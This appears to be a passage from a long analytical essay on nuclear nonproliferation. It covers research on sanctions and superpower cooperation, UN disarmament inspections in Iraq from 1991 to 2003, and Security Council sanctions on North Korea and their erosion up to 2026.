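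Coe and Vaynman found support for the model in records of the negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. But they inferred from the model, rather than measured directly, that the system substantially reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti also disputes the motive. In a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017, *Article Review Forum 68*), he argues that Soviet leaders worried about Germany all along, and that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other and both needed a stable Europe. Whatever the motive, the two governments that had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan cooperated closely once the aim was to restrain third parties.

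### The sanctions nobody had to impose

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deterred governments that depended on the United States from seeking the bomb. In the late 1970s, American laws made it credible that a state seeking the bomb would lose aid and trade, and these governments could see this coming. Those that started nuclear programmes anyway were isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions that followed usually failed. Miller therefore considers the poor record of sanctions misleading, because it includes only the governments that went ahead.

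Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. Consistent with the argument, Miller found that dependence on the United States went with restraint, especially after the threat became credible. Miller addresses the selection problem by identifying which states the threat should have frightened, rather than by matching. The timing makes the threat's effect hard to isolate, because the exporters tightened their rules and many more states joined the NPT in the same decade, and countries close to the United States probably took part in both more readily than others.

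In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have been no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a government more to lose from sanctions. This partly supports the treaty's promise to share civil technology, which looks reckless if one considers only how that technology could help a state build a bomb.

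The sanctions in Miller's data were American, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them, and Washington could threaten them before a country had broken any treaty. The UN had less success with South Africa. In 1977 the Council imposed a binding arms embargo and forbade all states to help South Africa make nuclear weapons. The government, already isolated because of apartheid, went on to build six bombs from uranium it had enriched itself.

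South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without being forced to by an ally. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after taking office in 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. The government wanted to end the country's isolation and may also have been reluctant to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and two years later admitted that it had built the weapons. Inspectors then accounted for all the material, confirming a disarmament they had not caused.

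The United States also eased its pressure when other aims mattered more. It tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building the bomb, and when that failed, it urged them not to test or display what they had. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan's help, and Defence Secretary Harold Brown said that objections to the Pakistani programme would be "set aside for the time being".

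### Air strikes and moral restraint

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In a model by the political scientists Bas and Coe, a state cannot see its rival's programme clearly and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. It may attack too late, or start a war over a programme that was not close to success. Attacks can therefore stop a few advanced programmes, but they do little to explain why many states never began one.

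Robichaud thinks guarantees, controls and threats may matter less than a shared belief that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have signed a treaty keeping the region free of nuclear weapons. In Sweden, opposition inside the governing party helped turn the country against a bomb that its armed forces had wanted in the 1950s. The influence of such beliefs is hard to test, because a government that obeys a norm behaves like one that never saw a use for the weapon. Neighbours can also reassure each other without the NPT. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses research by Tatiana Coutto on Argentina and Brazil, rivals that stayed outside the treaty and built trust through their own nuclear agreements.

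### The allies reconsider

Doubts about American protection have revived debate among US allies about nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Friedrich Merz, about to become German chancellor, wanted talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear protection. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered European allies a closer association with French nuclear forces. In South Korean polls, about 70 percent or more of respondents regularly favour their country having its own bomb. An essay in the policy journal American Affairs argues that Washington was wrong to keep the bomb from Ukraine and to stop Germany from considering one.

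The debates fit the alliance explanation better, because a change of attitude in Washington should not have unsettled so many governments if the treaty and the norm were the main restraints. But none of these allies is known to have launched a weapons programme, and the European leaders have mainly discussed protection by France and Britain, which the NPT allows. The treaty still seems to affect which options a government is willing to discuss in public.

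Gerzhoy's argument gives the most reason for concern. An ally that already expects the Americans to leave has little to fear from a threat to leave, so a weaker guarantee makes the ally want a bomb more and leaves Washington less able to prevent it. Miller's work suggests that Washington could still use an ally's economic dependence as leverage, if it were willing to. Bell (2023) argued that the sources of American influence were declining and that the United States would have to "pay more" for non-proliferation agreements. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) adds that rivalry with Russia and China is weakening the cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe. Rivalry alone need not end that cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the NPT.

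South Korea is the US ally to watch most closely. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and agreed to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing. Any such plants would be under safeguards, and South Korea says they would be for fuel. Fifty years earlier, the United States had threatened the alliance to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant.

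## Iraq, 1991 to 2003

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, before it started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had checked the reactor's fuel that January and found none missing. Israel believed that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs and that inspections would not stop it.

The agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, explained what his inspectors could have detected, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Iraq could have removed the fuel, which was 93 percent enriched, but inspectors counted the fuel elements and checked them for dummies. It could also have surrounded the reactor core with natural uranium to breed plutonium, perhaps 8 kilograms a year, or one significant quantity. Eklund said an inspector would have seen a uranium blanket that large just by looking. But inspectors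 had to visit often enough to see it, and five months had passed since the last inspection.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981). It called on Israel to open its own nuclear plants to inspection and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no penalty. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had made clear that her government would accept nothing "unfairly punitive".

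Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that Israel's bombing of the reactor had made them switch from reactors to secret uranium enrichment. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of those inspectors, reports this account but adds that nobody knows what Iraq had intended to do with the reactor. The officials had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. If they were telling the truth, the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors could monitor with a programme hidden from them.

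### A secret programme at an inspected site

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War, and much of the design information was public. The method uses so much electricity that foreign experts assumed nobody would choose it. Iraq had plenty of cheap power, and export controls did not cover the parts. Iraq ordered the iron for its magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished the pieces at home.

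Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha, near the buildings where IAEA inspectors checked declared material. Iraq was also building centrifuges from leaked European designs.

The separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had room for 70 machines and could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Eight machines were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Iraq declared that the plant had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Given how little the plant had produced, their estimate assumes that Iraq's engineers would have got the rest of it working, which Davis and Kay were not sure of. After invading Kuwait, Iraq also tried to get bomb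 material sooner by recovering highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel.

American pilots bombed Tarmiya without knowing what it was. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and when reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out, the coalition destroyed the site. Inspectors' discoveries after the war led the IAEA to draw up the Additional Protocol. The Security Council had already given inspectors in Iraq much greater powers than the Protocol would.

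### The terms of the ceasefire

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after the fighting stopped, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms for a formal ceasefire. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq accepted the terms three days later.

Iraq had 15 days to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work and its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, including any that Iraq had not declared, and supervise the destruction of what it found. The IAEA would do the same for the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. Long-term monitoring would follow to make sure Iraq did not restart its programmes.

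The nuclear terms were much stricter than the NPT's. Resolution 687 forbade Iraq to have highly enriched uranium or the plants that make it, even under inspection, and put its existing weapons-grade material under the IAEA's "exclusive control" until the agency could remove it. The consultants of 1946 had wanted an international body to hold such material in every country, and after Iraq's defeat in 1991 the UN obtained this power over Iraq alone.

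To make Iraq comply, the Council kept most of the trade embargo it had imposed after the invasion. Medicine was exempt, and Iraq could import food after notifying a sanctions committee, but it could not sell oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed. The veto usually protects a state from sanctions, but here any permanent member could keep them in place indefinitely by vetoing that agreement.

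The resolution allowed 45 days to draw up the plans for destruction and another 45 to carry them out. Many Council members and inspectors thought the whole job would take no more than a year.

### Trucks, documents and a car park

UNSCOM began with about a dozen officers and experts in New York, under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. The IAEA's Action Team started with three professionals and two clerks. Both relied on specialists lent by governments for a few weeks or months at a time. An agreement with Iraq in May 1991 let inspectors go anywhere without notice, copy any record, interview people, take samples and fly over the country. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, and governments passed on information from their intelligence services, which the IAEA had previously avoided using.

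The inspectors carried no weapons and depended on Iraqi guards for their safety. In June 1991 they tried to enter a military base at Abu Ghraib where satellite images had shown what looked like magnet parts. The guards kept them out for three days and then showed them an empty compound. Two days later the team arrived without warning at a second base, near Fallujah. Inspectors on a water tower saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues drove around the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqis fired shots. Under UN pressure, Iraq then admitted to its enrichment programme, but not to designing a bomb.

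In September, a team led by David Kay found evidence of the bomb design in records of the weapons programme in central Baghdad, across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. Iraqi officials would not let the team leave with the papers, and the inspectors spent four days in the car park, reading documents to headquarters by telephone. Iraq gave way after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.

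Other early confrontations ended similarly. In January 1993, according to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq refused to let the inspectors use their own aircraft. The Council declared a "material breach" of the ceasefire. American, British and French planes then bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq allowed the flights to resume.

The Council seemed ready to apply the lesson more widely. In January 1992, at its first meeting of heads of state and government, it declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, as Security Council Report's *The Security Council's Role in Disarmament and Arms Control* (2009) recounts. Chapter VII uses similar wording for the situations in which the Council may impose sanctions or authorise force, so the declaration implied that the Council could act against a state's weapons programme even if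 the state had not invaded anyone. But it was a statement rather than a binding resolution, and it concerned the spread of weapons to new owners, not the arsenals that the permanent members already had.

### What the inspectors destroyed, and what they could not account for

Between 1991 and 1994, Iraqi workers under UNSCOM's supervision destroyed 22,000 filled chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tons of ingredients for those agents, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Baute, the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, reports in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that nuclear disarmament was practically complete by early 1994. By then no plutonium or highly enriched uranium remained in the country, and the inspectors had demolished every building designed for the weapons programme.

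Biological weapons were harder to find, because a plant that grows germs can look like an ordinary laboratory or factory. Iraq first said it had no biological programme, then said it had done only defensive research. On 1 July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, it admitted to an offensive programme but denied having filled any weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, the government admitted it had filled weapons and led inspectors to a large collection of documents hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel's defection certainly sped up the disclosure, and people who doubt inspections often give him the credit for it, but the inspectors had extracted the first admission before he left.

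In the summer of 1991, Iraq had also secretly destroyed many missiles and chemical and biological weapons, along with the records, to keep inspectors from learning how much it had owned. When it later admitted this, it could not prove that it had destroyed everything. Inspectors dug up fragments in the desert and counted them, but the totals never quite matched. Iraq therefore had to prove that it had no weapons, which UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

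### How the pressure weakened

The embargo greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis. Oil had earned nearly all the country's foreign currency, and the war had wrecked its power stations and water treatment plants. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine under UN supervision, but Saddam refused the terms. He accepted a revised "oil-for-food" scheme only in 1996. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the sanctions.

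The best-known claim was that sanctions had killed half a million children. It drew support from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The survey found that in the parts of Iraq Saddam controlled, the death rate of children under five had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. But several large surveys after 2003 found no such rise. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in BMJ Global Health that the Iraqi government had rigged the earlier data. The later surveys are more credible, because Saddam's government had a motive and an opportunity to interfere with the earlier one. They do not show that the embargo was harmless, since people can be hungry, ill and poor without a sharp rise in child deaths.

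Many people believed the figure at the time, however, and it made the embargo difficult to defend. France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, and their companies stood to gain. The United States also undermined the embargo. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that her government did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. In Resolution 687 the Security Council had promised that Iraq could sell oil again if it gave up its weapons, but with an American veto likely, Saddam had little reason to believe it.

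UNSCOM also lost its reputation for independence. Its best experts worked for governments, mainly Western ones, and it needed those governments' intelligence to find what Iraq was hiding. The Iraqi security services that moved the documents also guarded Saddam, so information about how they hid documents was also useful for learning how they protected him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, usually as an excuse to obstruct them, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true.

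From 1996 Iraq increasingly shut inspectors out of "sensitive" and "presidential" sites. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in February 1998, but it did not last, and Iraq ended all cooperation on 31 October. It backed down two weeks later under the threat of air strikes. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, then reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and on 16 December he withdrew his staff because of the coming attack. American and British aircraft began four days of bombing while the Council was still discussing his report. Politicians later said, wrongly, that Saddam had thrown the inspectors out. Iraq did not let them return for almost four years.

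### UNMOVIC and the road to war

According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes, but warned that important questions remained and that the risk would grow without inspections. In December the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq rejected the resolution.

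The new commission, UNMOVIC, corrected several of UNSCOM's weaknesses. The UN employed nearly all the inspectors itself. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but it would give them none in return. At least two laboratories had to test each sample, and Iraq received a portion so that it could check the results.

UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq until the United States threatened to invade. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) stated as fact that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had to make a complete declaration within 30 days and let inspectors go anywhere. If it failed, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The resolution also recalled earlier warnings of "serious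 consequences".

The more than 12,000 pages that Iraq delivered in December contained little new about its weapons. Iraq was more forthcoming about access, and by the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC had over 200 people in the country. UNMOVIC found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying its stock. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though he needed more time to finish his work. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, asked for months rather than years to complete inspections.

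The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution that would have cleared the way for war. They withdrew the draft on 17 March because they could not find nine votes and France had threatened a veto. The inspectors left Iraq the next day. Boese reports in *Unfinished Business in Iraq* that on 19 March, hours before the invasion began, the inspectors sent the Council their plans for the remaining work.

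### Whether the war was lawful

The American and British governments argued that they already had permission to use force. Resolution 678, which authorised the 1991 war, had also allowed force to restore peace and security in the area. Resolution 687 reaffirmed that authorisation and made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. On this reading, the ceasefire had only suspended the permission, and a serious breach by Iraq would revive it. Resolution 1441 had found such a breach, and required the Council to discuss any further failure but not to vote again. The air raids of 1993 were a precedent. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave Parliament this argument on 17 March, although he had privately advised ten days earlier that a second resolution would be the safest course.

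Opponents replied that the Council had made the ceasefire and only the Council could end it. The last paragraph of Resolution 687 says the Council will take "such further steps as may be required" and doesn't mention individual states. The Council had declared a breach and warned Iraq days before the 1993 raids, but most of its members opposed an attack in 2003. The American and British ambassadors had also assured the other members, when voting for Resolution 1441, that it contained no automatic trigger for war.

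The opponents had the better case, because the revival argument would have allowed any government in the 1991 coalition to restart the war twelve years later, even if the Security Council, which had authorised the original war, objected. Annan said in 2004 that the invasion was illegal. The dispute had no practical consequences for the invaders, because two of them could veto any response by the Council.

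### What the searchers found

After the invasion, the United States sent about 1,400 people, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The group was much larger than UNSCOM or UNMOVIC had ever been, and nobody could refuse it entry. Its first leader, David Kay, had spent four days in the Baghdad car park in 1991. He had expected to find weapons, but in January 2004 he said that "we were all wrong".

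The Group's report that autumn concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and had stayed vague about what weapons he had partly because he wanted Iran to fear him. American troops later found several thousand old chemical shells, many of them corroded, all made before 1991.

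ElBaradei's assessment had therefore been right, and UNMOVIC had been right not to claim that weapons existed just because Iraq could not account for them. Baute attributes the IAEA's accuracy to its independence from any one government's politics. He was defending his own office, but its record was clearly better than that of the national intelligence agencies, which had far more money and spies.

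It is harder to say how much of the disarmament was due to inspections. UNMOVIC argues that monitoring deterred Iraq, because Iraq worked on banned missiles only when inspectors were absent or had not yet set up their monitoring. While the inspectors were away from 1999 to 2002, Iraq imported at least 380 rocket engines. But it did not rebuild its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in those years, although Davis and Kay had predicted in 1992 that it would probably restart the nuclear programme if left alone. The inspectors' earlier demolitions, the shortage of money and fear of another war are all plausible reasons why it didn't.

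### Could the Council do it again?

Iraq accepted Resolution 687 because it had just lost the war over Kuwait. Most members of the coalition that defeated it would not have fought to remove a weapons programme they barely knew about. The Council had the opportunity to disarm Iraq because Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a bomb, a mistake that other governments have good reason to avoid.

The permanent members' unity in 1991 also came from unusual circumstances. The Soviet Union was close to collapse and wanted Western help, and China preferred to abstain rather than obstruct. Even then, the five were agreeing to disarm another country, not themselves. UNMOVIC considered agreement among them a prerequisite for effective inspection, and found that Iraq exploited every division between them.

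An embargo would in principle be the easiest condition to reproduce, but Iraq was unusually vulnerable to one because it depended on a single export, oil, which left through a few pipelines and ports that its neighbours and foreign navies could close. The suffering the embargo caused also turned governments against sanctions on a whole economy, and the Council has since preferred to target particular people, companies and goods. These sanctions harm civilians less but also put less pressure on a government.

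South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons programmes with much less trouble. Their governments had decided to disarm and invited inspectors to confirm it, so the inspectors did not need Resolution 687's powers. UNMOVIC thought its right to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print" for future inspections. When the Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, the commission had a roster of 350 trained experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. UNMOVIC asked governments to find a way to preserve that capacity, but they did not create a permanent UN inspectorate for biological weapons or missiles.

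## North Korea, 1993 to 2026

While UN inspectors were still looking for Saddam Hussein's weapons, the IAEA caught North Korea, another NPT member, hiding nuclear work, and this time it did so by measurement. North Korea had put off inspections for years after joining the treaty. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results contradicted the declaration.

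### What the plutonium samples showed

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore contain the two isotopes in the same proportions. The North Korean samples did not match each other. They also did not fit the time the fuel had supposedly spent in the reactor, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

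Analysts could also date the plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed one year after separation and about 14 percent after three years. The North Korean samples had several ages, so they could not all have come from the single operation of 1990.

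The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites at Yongbyon that it believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 its officials had briefly seen the visible part of a building at one site, and they later learned that it had an underground level. North Korea said that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that a military site was not exempt from inspection if there was reason to think it relevant. It formally asked for access on 9 February 1993.

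North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, citing American "nuclear threats" and accusing the IAEA of bias. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

### A freeze instead of sanctions

The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May 1993, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors do their work, but threatened no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a month later, one day before it would have taken effect, but only after direct talks with the United States.

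In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors select and sample them. Each rod's position would have helped to show whether this fuel was the reactor's first load or had secretly replaced an earlier one. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, warned that his inspectors might no longer be able to tell, and that some Council members raised the possibility of sanctions. North Korea said it would regard sanctions as an act of war. The American government was considering an air strike on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, willing to negotiate.

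The United States and North Korea signed the resulting deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors, all under IAEA inspection. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea did not have to account for the plutonium it had already made until the consortium was ready to deliver the first reactor's main nuclear parts.

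This left the question the inspectors had raised in 1992 unanswered. The freeze was still valuable because one of the unfinished reactors, which North Korea had planned to complete in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten bombs. But the replacement reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network.

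### The withdrawal

American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted the reactor. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of the treaty's three-month notice period in 1993.

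The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council again in February. The Council met in April but took no action. China opposed any criticism of North Korea and preferred talks. That August it began hosting them, with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia taking part. The United States was busy with Iraq and also wanted North Korea's neighbours to be involved. In September 2005 North Korea promised in principle to give up its weapons. The agreement soon broke down over who should act first, and over North Korean money frozen in a Macau bank after action by the US Treasury.

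The Council could have acted in 2003, whether or not the withdrawal was valid. By the time it imposed sanctions, North Korea had probably separated the plutonium in the 1994 fuel, which was enough for five or six bombs. It may already have had material for one or two more. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

### From luxury goods to coal and oil

Five days after the test, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, under Article 41 of the Charter. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and created a sanctions committee. The Council then added sanctions after further tests, and the main steps were these:

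| Resolution | What North Korea had done | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods, and on selling it luxuries; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on all its arms exports and most arms imports; a panel of experts |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers that could help the weapons programmes |
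| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test, satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap of about $400 million on coal exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | First intercontinental missile tests | Complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports and most joint ventures; cap on refined oil imports |
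| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; ban on machinery imports; all workers abroad to go home within two years |

For the first decade of sanctions, the Security Council mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the ruling elite. North Korea's trade with China roughly quadrupled between 2006 and 2014. From 2016 the Council targeted the whole economy, as it had in Iraq, though with exemptions for humanitarian aid. China and Russia voted for every step but would not accept the full oil embargo that the United States wanted in 2017.

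South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 percent in 2018, to about $240 million, and imports by 31 percent. The figures exclude smuggling, but such a large fall in exports means that China, which buys most of them, was enforcing much of the ban.

### How the experts checked, and how North Korea cheated

The panel of experts, whose eight members included a Russian and a Chinese national, investigated whether governments were enforcing the sanctions. Its two reports a year drew on satellite images, shipping records and information from governments. It could not compel anyone to answer its questions, and it had no access to North Korea's nuclear plants. The IAEA's inspectors had returned in 2007 under another freeze, but North Korea expelled them in 2009.

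The panel described tankers that switched off their tracking signals and pumped oil into North Korean ships at sea. North Korea exported coal the same way, on ships with false names and papers. The committee worked by consensus, so any member government could block its findings. When the United States complained in 2018 and 2019 that North Korea had exceeded the oil cap, Russia and China stopped the committee from ordering a halt to deliveries.

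Computer theft has since become a larger source of money than the banned exports that remained in 2018. In January 2026 the American government said North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is over eight times the country's recorded exports in 2018. Most of the stolen cryptocurrency came from a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that North Korea also uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons. The Council designed its sanctions to restrict shipping and banking, and measures such as the coal ban do not prevent hacking.

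### The permanent members fall out

Resolution 2397 committed the Council to restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in 2022, and the United States proposed lower oil caps. On 26 May, thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. Until then, the Council had adopted every sanctions resolution on North Korea unanimously.

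China and Russia argued that North Korea had paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018 and received no relief in return. They had a point, since the Council had said it was ready to ease sanctions as well as tighten them. But it had offered to ease them only in return for compliance, and North Korea had gone on making bomb material. Their rivalry with Washington probably mattered more. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the vote, and China no longer saw much benefit in helping the Americans.

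By 2024 Russia had a more direct interest. Western governments accused it of buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and the panel was investigating. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 30 April. The Council postponed the renewal vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but the talks apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal, which would have let it end them with a veto.

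Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that thirteen members voted to renew the panel, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. In a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024), five governments accused Russia of trying "to silence independent, objective investigations" into its own violations as well as North Korea's. Russia said the panel had become a tool of the West. The panel closed. In 2026, a veto would also stop a panel for Iran.

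The sanctions remain in force. They have no end date, so a single veto can keep them in place, as with the embargo on Iraq.

### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work. In 2025 it published reports on military cooperation between North Korea (the DPRK) and Russia, and on North Korean hackers. Its third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, appeared in September 2026.

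The MSMT estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after the deadline for sending them home. It estimates that there are 35,600 to 101,280 of these workers, in at least 17 countries. Most are in China, but Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 by the end of 2025, some of them building military drones. The MSMT describes a Russian scheme that disguises workers as students. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

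The ranges are wide because it is hard to count people whom the host governments are hiding. The MSMT told 35 governments in advance what it planned to publish, and some have acted on its findings. After the report on hackers, Argentina froze assets and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger, according to Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026). But the eleven participants are the United States and its partners, and much of the evidence comes from their own governments. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) finds that some Council members give the team less authority than they gave the panel. The team can criticise Russia without Russia's permission, as the UN no longer can, but it is poorly placed to persuade governments that already distrust Washington.

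The UN's own committee still exists, but in August 2026 it had no chair because Security Council members could not agree on who should lead their committees that year. In November it amended one entry on its sanctions list.

China's trade with North Korea reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026). Much of this trade may be legal, since the sanctions do not cover everything, but it reduces the pressure on North Korea. In the same month, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads and was probably building another enrichment plant.

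On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They promised to work against nuclear proliferation (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026), but their joint statement left out North Korea's weapons (Radio Free Asia, 2026). President Trump said afterwards that the three had discussed "confronting dangers" on the Korean Peninsula. Three weeks earlier, the MSMT governments and the European Union had restated their support for the sanctions. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear-armed state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

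### Too late, too weak or hopeless from the start?

The Council imposed its first sanctions late, thirteen years after the IAEA's first report, and did not seriously restrict the economy for another decade. But the 2017 measures depended on China, which in 1993 would probably have vetoed them or left them unenforced because it feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb.

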